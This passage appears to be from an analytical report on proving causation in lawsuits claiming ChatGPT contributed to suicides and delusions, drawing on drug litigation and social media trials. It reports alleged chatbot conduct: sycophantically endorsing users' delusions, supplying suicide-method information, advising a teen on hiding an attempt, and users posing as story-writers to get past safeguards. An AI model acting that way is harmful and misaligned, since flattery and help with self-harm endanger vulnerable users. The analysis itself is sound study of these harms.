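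Many of those people would have used ChatGPT in the week they died, and some would have told it how they felt. So even if ChatGPT were harmless, there could be thousands of harrowing logs, far more than the 33 cases in the California proceeding. But the small number of suits doesn't clear OpenAI, because most bereaved families never sue and many never see the log.

The calculation also shows how much harm could go unnoticed. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 1 per cent, it would cause about 720 deaths a year, far too few to stand out in national statistics. If it also prevented 2,000 suicides a year, the total would fall, but that would not disprove the claims of families who lost someone because of it.

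### Suicide rates since ChatGPT appeared

No published study seems to have tested whether suicide rates rose with chatbot use. The closest is a study by Patel and colleagues of suicides after 988, a national crisis line, opened in July 2022. HealthDay's *Launch of 988 Lifeline Tied to Drop in Suicides* (2026) reports that, through December 2024, about 11 per cent fewer Americans aged 15 to 34 died by suicide than earlier trends predicted.

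Suicide rates among young adults in the US fell after the 988 crisis line opened. ChatGPT came out four months later, so an analyst who looked only at timing could credit the chatbot with the fall. Researchers had a better argument for the crisis line, because deaths fell most in the states where its use rose most, according to Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*, though they could not be sure it explained the whole drop.

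The falling suicide rate is poor evidence that chatbots are safe, though OpenAI might be tempted to cite it. Many things affect suicide rates, and a fall of 11 per cent would hide an increase of 1 per cent among chatbot users. The data also stop at the end of 2024, whereas the first eight suits in California concern harm in or after April 2025.

### What comparison would reveal an effect

A randomised trial with suicide as its outcome isn't feasible. If 10 people in every 100,000 would normally die by suicide in a year, the standard formula calls for about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. No ethics committee would approve keeping that many people on a suspect chatbot to see how many died. Existing trials are far smaller. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues,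 2026) rightly had a group with no chatbot, but only 185 adults across its three groups.

Researchers could instead start with several thousand people who died by suicide, match each with living people of the same age, sex and psychiatric history, and compare how both groups had used chatbots in the preceding months. This design works well for rare outcomes, but two people with the same diagnosis can be in very different states, and the one in more danger may talk to a chatbot more.

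For delusions, researchers could check whether a person's psychotic episodes begin more often in months of heavy chatbot use than in months of light use. Comparing people with themselves removes confounders that stay constant, such as genes or childhood, but not those that change, such as a sleepless week that causes both the episode and the heavy use.

OpenAI may already hold better data. Software companies often give a new version to a random selection of users before releasing it to everyone. If OpenAI did this with a more sycophantic version of GPT-4o, it could compare how often people in each group later showed signs of delusion or suicidal planning. This would also be the most relevant comparison in law, because it compares the disputed design with a safer one rather than with no chatbot. It would still measure only signs in conversations, not diagnoses or deaths, unless someone linked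 the accounts to medical records.

Any such study also has to define what the users were exposed to, because a chatbot, unlike a drug in tablet form, can change within months. OpenAI gave two versions of GPT-5 the same 1,000-plus difficult conversations about mental health. It judged 27 per cent of the August 2025 version's replies acceptable, and 92 per cent of the October version's. OpenAI chose the conversations to provoke failures and graded the replies by its own standards, so neither figure describes ordinary use. But a researcher who recorded only that someone "used GPT-5 in 2025" would combine two products that behaved very differently. If only the earlier one was dangerous, the average would understate that version's danger.

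Knowing the name of the model isn't enough either. Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and published their results in March 2025, before the harm in the first eight suits, so OpenAI may have changed the model in between. Two people using the same version on the same day can also get different replies, because ChatGPT uses information it has stored about each of them. Moore and colleagues could not identify the model used by nine of their 19 participants.

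Chatbots change quickly, so research on older models may overstate or understate the risks of newer ones. Newer models may be safer than GPT-4o, although *DelusionEval* (2026) reports that current ones still encourage delusions in tests. For a plaintiff harmed in 2025, a safer 2026 model matters mainly as an example of a better design.

### Applying Hill's list

The Bradford Hill considerations come out differently for the two harms.

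| Consideration | Suicide | Delusions |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | No relative risk available | No relative risk available |
| Consistency | Surveys link use to depression, but not to suicide | Doctors in several countries describe similar cases, without comparison groups |
| Specificity | Very low, since suicide has many causes | Low, though the delusions often concern the chatbot itself |
| Temporality | Suicidal thoughts often precede the conversations | Unclear in most cases; a few people had no earlier illness |
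| Dose-response | Untested | Many cases involve very heavy use, which illness could also explain |
| Plausibility | Replies that encourage suicide could influence someone in danger | A formal model and short experiments support the role of sycophancy |
| Coherence | Fits what is known about isolation as a risk | Fits the theory that unusual beliefs harden when nobody questions them |
| Experiment | None on suicidal behaviour | Sycophantic replies raise confidence in wrong answers; none on psychosis |
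| Analogy | People who urge others to die | Delusions that one person passes to another |

The empty first row is the most serious problem for both claims. Hill's list is a method for interpreting an association, and nobody has yet shown that psychosis or suicide is more common among chatbot users than among similar people who don't use chatbots. An expert could cite *Garner* to argue that no study has to state the exact conclusion, but the experts in that case had studies that found more lymphomas among exposed workers.

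On delusions, the expert could make a reasonable case on most of the other rows. Psychiatrists have long described patients who adopt the delusion of someone close to them and sometimes recover once the two are separated. A chatbot that endorses a false belief thousands of times could plausibly have a similar effect, and in the logs, some chatbots did endorse such beliefs. There is much better evidence that a chatbot can worsen an existing psychosis than that it can start one in a healthy person. A careful expert would present these as separate claims, since the judge might admit one and exclude the other.

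For suicide, most of the table is empty or unfavourable to the families, who may do better to argue that epidemiology is the wrong test. The court that convicted Michelle Carter for urging her boyfriend to kill himself did not require an estimate of how much text messages raise the risk of suicide. If a log shows ChatGPT urging a user to die in a similar way, a psychiatrist could draw on what is already known about how people influence someone in a suicidal crisis. OpenAI would answer that nobody has shown that people respond to software as they do to someone they love. That answer would be more persuasive if the log contained only months of sympathy and agreement, because the family would then need evidence that ordinary sycophancy can lead to suicide, which no study has tested.

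## Specific causation: whether the chatbot caused this person's harm

Even if researchers established that a chatbot raises its users' risk of suicide, a bereaved family would still have to persuade a jury that it harmed their relative, because some users would have died by suicide anyway. Researchers can estimate how many extra deaths occurred in a group, but not which users died because of the chatbot.

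### From a group to one person

In a hypothetical population, 100,000 people talk to a chatbot every day and 100,000 similar people never do. Over a year, 15 of the daily users and 10 of the non-users develop a delusional disorder. If chatbot use accounts for the whole difference, it caused five of the 15 cases among daily users. A patient picked at random from those 15 would have a one in three chance of being someone the chatbot had harmed.

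The same reasoning works for any relative risk (RR). For every case that would have happened anyway, the exposed group has RR cases, of which RR − 1 are extra. Dividing the extra cases by all the cases gives the probability of causation:

(RR − 1) ÷ RR

| Relative risk | Cases expected anyway | Extra cases | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 ÷ 15 = 33% |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 ÷ 20 = 50% |
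| 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% |

A civil jury has to find causation more likely than not, so a plaintiff who relies on relative risk alone needs one above 2. Some courts therefore ask for evidence that a product more than doubled the risk. The Ninth Circuit did so under California law in 1995, after the Supreme Court sent *Daubert* back to it, but it accepted that a lower relative risk might be enough in combination with other evidence.

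*Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a post on the legal blog Tortini, lists a breast implant decision in which the court thought a relative risk of 1.24 was too close to 1 to take seriously as proof. Under the formula, that figure gives a 19 per cent probability of causation.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Torts* (2005 draft) reports that courts generally let a jury decide specific causation when the product more than doubled the risk. Judge Conway consulted the summary it was drafted to succeed in *Garcia*. The association between product and harm must be causal and reliably measured, and the plaintiff must resemble the people studied in dose, age, health and exposure to other causes.

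A strict cut-off at 2 can be arbitrary. In the FDA's analysis of antidepressants in children, the relative risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour was 1.95, which gives a probability of causation of 49 per cent. But the confidence interval ran from 1.28 to 2.98, so the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 66 per cent. It would be odd for a family's case to depend on whether the estimate fell just above or just below 50 per cent.

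Nobody has estimated a relative risk for chatbots, and the formula would probably not help most families even if somebody did. Suppose ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 1 per cent, which would mean about 720 extra deaths a year on the rough figures used earlier. The relative risk would be 1.01, so the probability that ChatGPT caused any one user's suicide would be about 1 per cent. The hundreds of families bereaved because of ChatGPT would all fail in court if they had only the statistics.

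### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula gives an average, which can be badly wrong for a particular person. Suppose 100,000 people use a chatbot, and 120 of them become psychotic when researchers would have expected 100 without it. The relative risk is 1.2 and the probability of causation is 17 per cent. Now suppose all 20 extra cases were among 10,000 users with a family history of psychosis, who had 30 cases instead of the expected ten. For them the relative risk is 3 and the probability of causation is 67 per cent. For everyone else the probability is zero. A plaintiff who can show that he belongs to the vulnerable group therefore has a much better case than the average suggests, and OpenAI has a much better defence if he doesn't belong to it.

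The formula also counts only extra cases, so it can miss harms that the chatbot hastened. Suppose 12 people would each have a breakdown anyway, one a month from February to the following January, and a chatbot brings each breakdown forward by a month. By the end of December, all 12 have broken down, compared with 11 in a matched group without the chatbot. The relative risk is about 1.09 and the formula gives 8 per cent, although the chatbot hastened every breakdown.

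Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) responds to this objection by arguing that epidemiologists can calculate the relative risk within particular periods after exposure begins. In January, the first group has one breakdown and the other has none, which suggests the chatbot has an effect. But in February each group has one, so the relative risk is 1 even though the chatbot hastened that breakdown too. Calculating relative risk over shorter periods can therefore show that a product hastens harm, but not how many people it affected.

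The formula fails more seriously when a product saves some people and harms others. Suppose that without a chatbot, 100 of its users would have died by suicide in a year. The chatbot prevents 20 of those deaths but causes 20 others. The total is still 100, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives a zero probability that the chatbot caused any particular death, even though it caused a fifth of them. This could realistically happen with chatbots, since some users credit them with saving their lives.

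For any one of those 100 families, picked at random, there would be only a one in five chance that the chatbot caused the death, so the family would still lose without evidence about its own relative. But a judge would be wrong to dismiss all 100 suits because the average effect was zero. The families need some way to tell the deaths the chatbot caused from those it didn't.

### Ruling causes in and out

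In drug cases, experts usually try to show what caused one person's harm by differential etiology, which means listing the possible causes and ruling them in or out. Many courts call this "differential diagnosis", but the American Law Institute prefers "differential etiology" because a diagnosis identifies an illness and the dispute is about what caused it.

In the invented case of Daniel, the 19-year-old whose parents sued over his suicide, the parents' psychiatrist would first reconstruct his state of mind from medical records and interviews with people who knew him. The psychiatrist would then list everything that might have contributed, such as depression, a break-up, drinking, money trouble, a new medicine and the chatbot. Each item needs some evidence that it can lead to suicide.

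The psychiatrist would then compare each possible cause with the facts. A blood test might exclude alcohol. The break-up would be an unlikely cause if it happened a year earlier and Daniel had been cheerful since. Finally, the psychiatrist has to judge how likely each remaining cause is, allowing for causes that nobody has thought of.

The method's main weakness is in the second step. Ruling out Daniel's break-up, drinking and debts doesn't show that a chatbot can cause suicide. If the judge finds no admissible evidence of general causation, the chatbot should not have been included in the list of possible causes.

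Unknown causes also limit what ruling out alternatives can show. Suppose a product causes ten of every 100 cases of an illness, known alternatives cause 80, and the other ten are unexplained. Ruling out the known alternatives leaves the product and the unexplained causes equally likely. But if known alternatives cause only 30 cases and 60 are unexplained, ruling them out raises the probability that the product was the cause from 10 per cent to 14 per cent.

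Those sums assume that each case has a single cause, which is rarely true of suicide. Depression may make a person vulnerable, and a chatbot's reply may affect what they do about it. Daniel's psychiatrist therefore doesn't have to rule out depression as a cause. The parents need an opinion on whether Daniel would have survived his depression if the chatbot had behaved differently, and a process of elimination doesn't answer that.

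Judges do reject experts who apply the method carelessly. The Delaware Superior Court excluded the testimony of a doctor who blamed a woman's diabetes on Seroquel, an antipsychotic drug. The doctor had not adequately ruled out other likely causes, had relied improperly on the timing, and had not explained how the records she reviewed led to her conclusion.

The families suing OpenAI may be able to avoid the problem with the second step. The American Law Institute's draft treats general and specific causation as ways of organising an argument, not as separate elements that every plaintiff must prove. When studies of groups are unavailable or inconclusive, the two questions can merge into one. For example, a plaintiff who broke a leg in a car crash doesn't need an epidemiologist to prove that crashes can break legs, because people understand how it happens and there is usually no other explanation.

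This would help a family whose log shows a chatbot urging someone to die more than it would help a family whose log is full of sympathy. But a suicide, unlike a broken leg, nearly always has other possible explanations.

### How drug suits argued individual suicides

*Estates of Tobin Ex Rel. Tobin v. SmithKline* (U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming, 2001) depended on whether Paxil had affected Donald Schell, who killed his family and himself, in an unusual way. The judge recounts that David Healy, a psychiatrist who testified for the relatives, said that without the drug Schell "would be alive today and so would his family". Healy relied on Schell's medical records and on his bad reaction some years before to Prozac, a related drug. He concluded that Schell belonged to what the relatives called a "small vulnerable population" who react severely to such drugs.

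This is the argument about subgroups applied to one man. The manufacturer could object that an anxious man may be anxious on any drug, so his trouble with Prozac might have come from his illness. The judge agreed that timing alone couldn't prove causation and acknowledged that the manufacturer arguably had the stronger evidence, but he upheld the verdict because a reasonable jury could have believed Healy.

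The jury in *Tobin* had to find both that Paxil can cause some people to kill and that it was a cause of these deaths. *Causality and collateral estoppel* (2003) describes how a Utah family then tried to rely on the first finding in their own suit over a suicide. The Utah court refused to let them because it thought one jury should not "brand an entire product defective throughout the country" while scientists still disagreed, according to HarrisMartin's *Utah Federal Court Declines to Apply Collateral Estoppel to Paxil Suicide Case*. That ruling doesn't bind California's courts, but OpenAI would surely cite it if it lost the first bellwether trial and the next family tried to treat general causation as settled.

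*Daubert and Suicide Risk of Antidepressants in Children* recounts that the judge in the case of Matthew Miller, the Kansas boy who had taken Zoloft, excluded Healy's testimony partly because Healy had relied too narrowly on preselected information about Matthew. A psychiatrist who read only the excerpts in a family's complaint against OpenAI, and not the full chat log, would be open to the same criticism.

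Stewart Dolin, a 57-year-old lawyer in Chicago, died by suicide in July 2010 while taking a generic version of Paxil. His wife sued GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), which wrote the drug's label. *Dolin v. Smithkline Beecham Corporation, et al* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2017) gives an unusually full account of how each side explained his death.

Joseph Glenmullen, a psychiatrist testifying for Dolin's wife, listed 13 possible causes and eliminated all but one. He concluded that the drug had given Dolin akathisia, an agitated restlessness that can make it impossible to sit still. Dolin's long-standing therapist saw him the evening before he died and found him more anxious than ever. She rang him the next morning to suggest a sedative, which she had not done for any client in 30 years. A colleague noticed him struggling with simple legal questions, and a nurse who happened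 to be nearby saw him pacing just before he died.

GSK's psychiatrist, Anthony Rothschild, attributed Dolin's death to causes other than the drug. Dolin had a history of anxiety and depression, colleagues had criticised him harshly, his billable hours had fallen, and he was grieving for relatives. Rothschild also cited the high suicide rate among lawyers. The jury awarded Dolin's wife $3 million, though Judge William Hart wrote that it could have found for either side.

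The jury had also heard about two statistical analyses that would satisfy the doubled-risk rule. GSK's own analysis found that depressed patients on Paxil were 6.7 times as likely as those on a placebo to show suicidal behaviour, and the FDA's analysis of patients over 24 found a risk 2.76 times as high. The formula turns these ratios into probabilities of causation of 85 and 64 per cent. But GSK's ratio came from 11 suicide attempts among 3,455 patients on the drug and one among 1,978 on the placebo, so a second attempt in the placebo group would have roughly halved it.

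The choice of which events to count can change the estimated probability of causation. In its original application to sell Paxil, the company reported three suicide attempts among 554 placebo patients, but two of these had happened before the trials proper began. Removing them raised the odds ratio, which is close to the relative risk when a harm is rare, from 2.6 to 7.8. That would raise the probability of causation from 62 to 87 per cent. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana's *Entry on Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2010), from an earlier Paxil case, records GSK's reply that patients in those trials had spent about 14 times as long on the drug as on the placebo, and so had more time in which to attempt suicide while taking it.

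Dolin's wife never received the money because the Seventh Circuit reversed the verdict in *Dolin v. GlaxoSmithKline LLC* (2018). The court ruled that federal law had prevented GSK from adding the warning she wanted. The reversal did not depend on whether Paxil had caused the death.

Plaintiffs in the chatbot suits have no equivalent of akathisia. Doctors already recognised it as a side effect of Paxil, and witnesses could describe its outward signs, so Glenmullen could use it to link the drug to the death. He could also describe the suicide as a compulsion rather than a choice, which would suit California's exception for uncontrollable impulses. But Glenmullen blamed akathisia in at least two other antidepressant suits, including *Giles v. Wyeth, Inc* (2007) in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Illinois. A defendant could fairly ask what evidence would have led him to a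 different conclusion.

### Stopping and restarting

If a patient's symptom disappears when they stop a drug and returns when they restart it, doctors can learn a good deal from that one patient about whether the drug caused it. This might happen once by coincidence, but coincidence would be hard to believe if it happened several times. A suicide can't recur, so experts have to look for this pattern in the agitation or suicidal thoughts that came before it.

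Schell's case loosely resembled a restart, since he had reacted badly to one drug and then took a similar one. Dolin's history was evidence against the drug as the cause, because he had taken paroxetine several times before, once for over a year, without becoming suicidal. In *Dolin v. Smithkline Beecham Corporation, et al* (2015), Judge James Zagel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois recounts Glenmullen's explanation that Dolin may have become more sensitive with age. Zagel left GSK to challenge that explanation at trial. It is possible, but an expert could use it to explain away almost any patient's earlier tolerance of a drug.

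Suppose a man believes that ChatGPT has revealed a secret code to him. His wife takes his laptop away, and within three weeks he begins to doubt the code. He then logs in again, and by the weekend he is convinced again. The exact dates of the gap are in the chat log, and his wife can describe what he was like during it.

Several other explanations need to be ruled out. She probably took the laptop when he was at his worst, and people at their worst often improve anyway. He may have slept more or started medication in the same weeks. He may also have gone back to ChatGPT because his illness was returning.

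A chatbot's influence might also last much longer than a drug's, because the man will remember what he read. If he stays deluded without his laptop, that is only weak evidence that ChatGPT didn't contribute. Someone attached to a chatbot might even get worse on losing it. Sewell Setzer's parents confiscated his phone a few days before he died. A plaintiff could interpret a decline after such a loss as a sign of dependence, and a defendant as a sign that the chatbot had been helping.

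A change of model can be better evidence, particularly when the company chooses the date. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people stopped talking to GPT-4o for reasons unrelated to their health. If a man's delusions faded that week while his job, sleep and medication stayed the same, the most likely cause would be something particular to GPT-4o. A design claim needs this kind of comparison, in which he used a chatbot both before and after the change.

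Even then, ChatGPT may have carried over stored details about him, and he may have talked to it less because he disliked the new version. No published study seems to have checked whether users' delusions eased when their model changed. OpenAI could check this in its records of thousands of accounts, but a family has only one account to examine.

### What a chat log adds

Experts in drug cases often know little about the person's exposure to the drug. Dolin filled his prescription 18 days before he died, but Judge Hart concluded that he took the drug for only about six of those days. The autopsy confirmed that the drug was in his body but could not show what it was doing to him. A chat log, by contrast, records the time of every message, the full text of every reply, and the user's own account of what he was thinking.

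The closest thing in the Paxil suits was the journal of Rick Tucker, a Catholic priest in Indiana who died by suicide in September 2002, three weeks after his doctor prescribed the drug. His sister sued GSK. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana, Glenmullen used the journal to argue that Tucker had been stressed but not clinically depressed before taking Paxil, and had then declined sharply.

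The journal left the cause of Tucker's decline unclear. Two days after the prescription, he wrote in one of the bleakest entries that he wanted to live but also wanted "out of the pain". Glenmullen saw this entry as the start of a decline caused by Paxil. But Tucker had asked for medication because he was already having panic attacks, so the decline might have begun before he took the first tablet. GSK also argued that Glenmullen had ignored entries from 1995 and 1997 that could describe similar symptoms.

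The two sides also disagreed about what counted as a rival cause. Tucker was terrified of a forthcoming audit of his parish. GSK treated the audit as a possible reason for his death. Glenmullen treated the terror as a symptom of the drug, because neither a friend who had checked the books nor the auditors found anything wrong. But Tucker had told his psychologist that he had advanced himself some money and that the church would find out. The judge allowed the jury to hear Glenmullen's testimony.

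The same dispute will arise over loneliness in the chatbot cases. OpenAI can point to a user's messages about having no friends as evidence of a separate cause. His family can reply that he had friends until he began spending his nights talking to ChatGPT. The chat log may support the family's account if he mentioned friends often in the first month and hardly at all by the sixth.

A log can also show where an idea came from. Lawyers call a disease with only one known cause a signature of the substance that causes it, and an invented name can identify its source in a similar way. If ChatGPT made up the name of a secret society and a user later told his doctor that this society was following him, the log would prove that ChatGPT supplied the content of his delusion. But people with psychosis have long built delusions out of whatever was around them, including radio and television, so he might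 have become ill without ChatGPT and believed something else.

What a user writes about his motives is useful but not always reliable. He may exaggerate to get a stronger reaction, pretend to be writing a story to get past a safeguard, or not understand why he feels as he does. If he opens ChatGPT only on bad nights, an expert who reads only those chats would think he was never happy. His descriptions of his life may also reflect the chatbot's earlier replies. If the chatbot has repeatedly told him that his family doesn't understand him, his later complaint that nobody understands him isn't independent evidence of how his family behaved.

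The chat log leaves out nearly everything that happened offline, such as an argument at dinner, a humiliation at school or a drink. Experts need phone records, medical notes and witnesses to reconstruct those events. The log also can't show what the user would have done with different replies or without the chatbot.

### The dispute over Adam Raine's log

Both sides in *Raine* rely on the same conversations. Adam's parents blame his death on "deliberate design choices", as Bloomberg Government reported. They say he began by asking ChatGPT for help with homework and gradually came to confide in it. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that he told it about suicidal thoughts in December 2024 and that it gave him information about methods. After he attempted suicide in March, they allege, it advised him on hiding the signs. They say it only sometimes offered crisis resources.

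OpenAI answered in November 2025 that a full reading of the log shows that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI relied on the 100 or more directions to seek help, and on Adam telling the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that in the days and weeks before he died, he told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted.

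Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder for his parents to prove but-for causation, because they make it more likely that he would have died without ChatGPT. But they don't make it probable, because most people who have suicidal thoughts never die by suicide, and by OpenAI's account Adam had lived with his for several years. His parents can ask what changed in the last few months. OpenAI can reply that depression often worsens in adolescence without any chatbot, and that a boy who was getting worse might well have used ChatGPT more.

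Adam's history is a weaker defence under the substantial factor test, but his parents can't use that test to avoid the but-for question. California drops the but-for requirement only when two independent causes were each enough to produce the harm, as when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed. To use that exception, the Raines would have to prove that ChatGPT's replies would have led to his death even without his earlier despair, which would be very hard and isn't what they allege.

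OpenAI's account of Adam's history apparently comes from what he told ChatGPT. A depressed person may remember the past as bleaker than it was, so his medical records and the people who knew him at 13 or 14 would be a useful check. OpenAI also can't easily treat his messages as reliable about his past but unreliable about how much he depended on ChatGPT.

ChatGPT's 100 or more directions to seek help support OpenAI's but-for argument only if its other replies did no harm. A doctor who tells a patient 100 times to see a specialist can still cause his death by prescribing a drug that makes him worse. To test the Raines' claim, a jury would have to imagine that ChatGPT gave Adam the same advice to seek help but not the replies the Raines object to. Under the substantial factor test, OpenAI could argue that the advice outweighed any harmful replies. A psychiatrist could look at what Adam wrote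 after each direction, but simply comparing those messages with his others would mislead, because ChatGPT presumably suggested help when he seemed to be at his worst.

Both sides quote totals that prove less than they seem to. The Raines say Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, about six times as often. But chatbots write long replies, and a single reply that twice urged him to call a suicide crisis line would add two mentions, so the ratio doesn't show that ChatGPT kept raising the subject. OpenAI's count of 100 directions to seek help doesn't show that ChatGPT responded to most flagged messages this way. Fortune reports that the company's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, so even if each direction answered a different flagged message, more than 270 received none.

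Adam's reported attempts to reach other people complicate both accounts. If they happened, ChatGPT had not completely replaced the people in his life, which weakens any claim that it isolated him. If his parents were among the people he approached, it is also less certain that alerting a parent would have saved him. But if he was still asking for help a few days before he died, he may not have made up his mind, and ChatGPT's replies in those days could have mattered a great deal. The log contains only what he told ChatGPT about these attempts, but the people he named can testify about whether he approached them and what he said.

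The family's best evidence on causation is probably ChatGPT's alleged help with planning, because it came in the last weeks before his death and concerned the act itself. As in the Florida State University case, OpenAI could argue that he would have found the same information elsewhere, but that is a weak answer to a claim that ChatGPT encouraged him. To establish but-for causation, his parents need to prove only that he would have survived that April without ChatGPT's replies, not that he would have lived to old age. Evidence that he would have died soon afterwards could still reduce the damages.

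If the full log matches the family's allegations, a jury could easily find that ChatGPT's contribution was more than trivial. It is much less certain whether Adam would have lived without that contribution, and neither side's totals help much in deciding this.

### When the plaintiff can testify

Allan Brooks, who alleges that ChatGPT gave him a delusional disorder, can provide much of the evidence that is missing in *Raine*. He can say what he meant by a message, what else was happening that week, and whether he believed ChatGPT when it praised his ideas. OpenAI's lawyers can question him about these answers. If he stopped using ChatGPT or tried another chatbot, he can also say whether his beliefs changed.

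His testimony still has weaknesses. He has a financial interest in blaming ChatGPT, and an illness that distorted his judgement may also have distorted his memory of how it began. His claim that he would have stayed well without ChatGPT is a guess. But both sides can check his account against the log. If he testifies that he never doubted the chatbot, but the log contains a dozen messages in which he asks whether he is going mad, the jury can read them.

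Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports on a claim brought by a man with bipolar disorder who shared intense delusions with ChatGPT. He alleges that it drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. His claim may be harder to prove in one respect but easier in another, because he only has to prove that a chatbot can worsen an existing illness, which is the better-supported claim.

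But he has to separate the harm ChatGPT did from the harm his illness would have done anyway. Bipolar episodes can become severe without any encouragement, so his getting worse proves little. His psychiatrist could compare this episode with earlier ones. If he had had five in the past ten years, all shorter and none involving a suicide attempt, that would be some evidence that ChatGPT had made this one worse. OpenAI would then look for anything else that was new, such as a missed prescription or a lost job, and unlike Adam Raine, he can be asked about such things.

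## The social media trials as the nearest test

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided a case much like Allan Brooks's, except that it concerned Instagram and YouTube. A 20-year-old woman, identified in court papers as K.G.M., testified that the apps had damaged her mental health. The jury found for her, and the award came to $6 million.

K.G.M.'s case is the closest test so far for the suits against OpenAI. K.G.M.'s lawyers had to get a claim that software caused psychological harm past the court's screening of expert testimony, in the state where most of the ChatGPT suits are pending. Thousands of other young people and relatives have sued Meta (Instagram and Facebook), Google (YouTube), TikTok and Snap (Snapchat). The companies deny putting profit ahead of young users' safety.

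Judge Carolyn Kuhl oversees the coordinated California social media suits. Her rulings don't bind Judge Schulman, who has the ChatGPT cases, because one trial judge's decisions aren't precedents for another, but he has to apply the same state law.

### Which experts could testify

The plaintiffs offered 11 experts on general causation, and the companies asked Kuhl to exclude them all. Her 87-page ruling for the Los Angeles County Superior Court, issued in September 2025, addresses ten of them individually.

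| Expert | Background | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Gary Goldfield | Health researcher | Admitted, except on what the companies knew |
| Kara Bagot | Child psychiatrist | Admitted, except on what the companies knew or intended |
| Arturo Bejar | Former Meta safety engineer | May say that features encourage excessive use, but not that use causes mental illness |
| Drew Cingel | Communication researcher | Admitted |
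| Anna Lembke | Addiction psychiatrist | Admitted |
| Dimitri Christakis | Paediatrician | Admitted |
| Ramin Mojtabai | Psychiatrist and epidemiologist | Admitted |
| Eva Telzer | Neuroscientist | Admitted |
| Jean Twenge | Psychologist | Admitted |
| Lotte Rubaek | Clinical psychologist | Excluded on general causation |

The eleventh expert, Stuart Murray, appears only in the companies' joint motion against the whole group, and Kuhl rejected the motion's general arguments. That is probably why *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025) reports that ten experts were admitted.

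OpenAI's lawyers will find Rubaek's exclusion the most useful part of the ruling. She leads a team in Denmark that treats young people who harm themselves, and Meta had put her on its advisory panel on suicide and self-injury. She planned to testify that social media can contribute to self-harm, eating disorders and suicide. But she had not reviewed the research systematically, and Kuhl held that treating patients didn't qualify her to say how a feature such as notifications affects young people in general. Much of the evidence that chatbots worsen delusions comes from psychiatrists describing their own patients. A psychiatrist whose only evidence is a case report could be excluded for the same reason.

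Bejar's testimony suggests what a former OpenAI engineer might be allowed to say. He had spent years at Meta testing safety features and studying how people used its apps, so Kuhl let him explain how endless scrolling and "likes" keep people online. He had no medical or epidemiological training, so he couldn't say that this makes them ill. An engineer could similarly testify that a change in training made GPT-4o more flattering, but the families would need someone else to connect flattery with psychosis.

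The researchers whose testimony Kuhl allowed relied on many studies with obvious weaknesses. Bagot, for example, used surveys that couldn't show whether social media use or low mood came first. She argued that nobody can run the ideal trial, because people know whether they are using Instagram, and that psychiatrists therefore look for findings that recur across many imperfect studies. Kuhl accepted this argument, following *Garner*, the diesel exhaust case, and distinguishing *Onglyza*, the diabetes drug case the companies relied on.

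Christakis cited a survey of American high school students in which frequent users of social media were 35 per cent more likely to report persistent sadness and 21 per cent more likely to have seriously considered suicide. He conceded that sad teenagers might use social media more. Kuhl thought this was a matter for the companies to raise in cross-examination. Even if social media caused the whole difference, a relative risk of 1.35 gives a probability of causation of only 26 per cent, so no individual could have won a case on these figures without evidence about their own circumstances.

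Twenge's testimony was more vulnerable to challenge than most. She had first learned about the Bradford Hill method from a blog post by Lembke, and she concluded that social media met all nine considerations. She did not explain how much weight she gave each one, and the same omission had helped get Robert Cabrera's testimony excluded in the acetaminophen litigation. But Kuhl held that an expert has to weigh the considerations when only some of them support the conclusion. Twenge thought they all did, so that requirement did not apply to her.

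This reasoning favours overconfident experts. Depression has so many causes that its link with social media can't be very specific, but an expert who admitted that would have had to explain more. Twenge did have other evidence, including experiments in which people who gave up or cut down on social media for at least two weeks became less lonely and depressed.

The companies also objected that several experts had grouped different psychiatric conditions. They relied on Judge Cote's decision to exclude the acetaminophen experts, who had analysed autism and ADHD together. Kuhl replied that the plaintiffs in her case alleged a wide range of emotional harm, not just two diagnoses. The Second Circuit has since rejected Cote's criticism. But this is of limited help to a family suing over a suicide, because grouping depression with anxiety is easier to justify than using a study of loneliness to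 explain a death.

### Separating the features from the posts

The companies' main objection to the whole group was that an expert who hadn't separated the effect of the platforms' features from the effect of the posts couldn't reliably blame the features. The distinction matters because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects a website from liability for publishing what other people post. If a girl develops an eating disorder after watching strangers' videos about dieting, she can't hold Instagram liable for leaving the videos up. She can sue over endless scrolling, but the harm it does depends largely on the posts she scrolls through.

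Kuhl thought this misunderstood both the law and the expert's job. A company can be liable even if other people's posts were a but-for cause of the harm, as long as its own design was a substantial factor and the plaintiff isn't suing over its decision to publish the posts. An expert on general causation has to say only that a feature can cause harm, not that nothing else can. Kuhl left the rest to the jury. She gave the example of an employment case in which a woman blames her depression on losing her job but was also getting divorced at the time. The jury has to decide how much of her depression to attribute to the employer.

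Her legal argument is convincing, but she added a scientific one that is much weaker. Many of the studies had found harm without distinguishing what people were looking at, and she wrote that this "tends to suggest" the features were responsible. But those studies can't rule out content as the cause, because people who use the platforms more also see more of what is on them.

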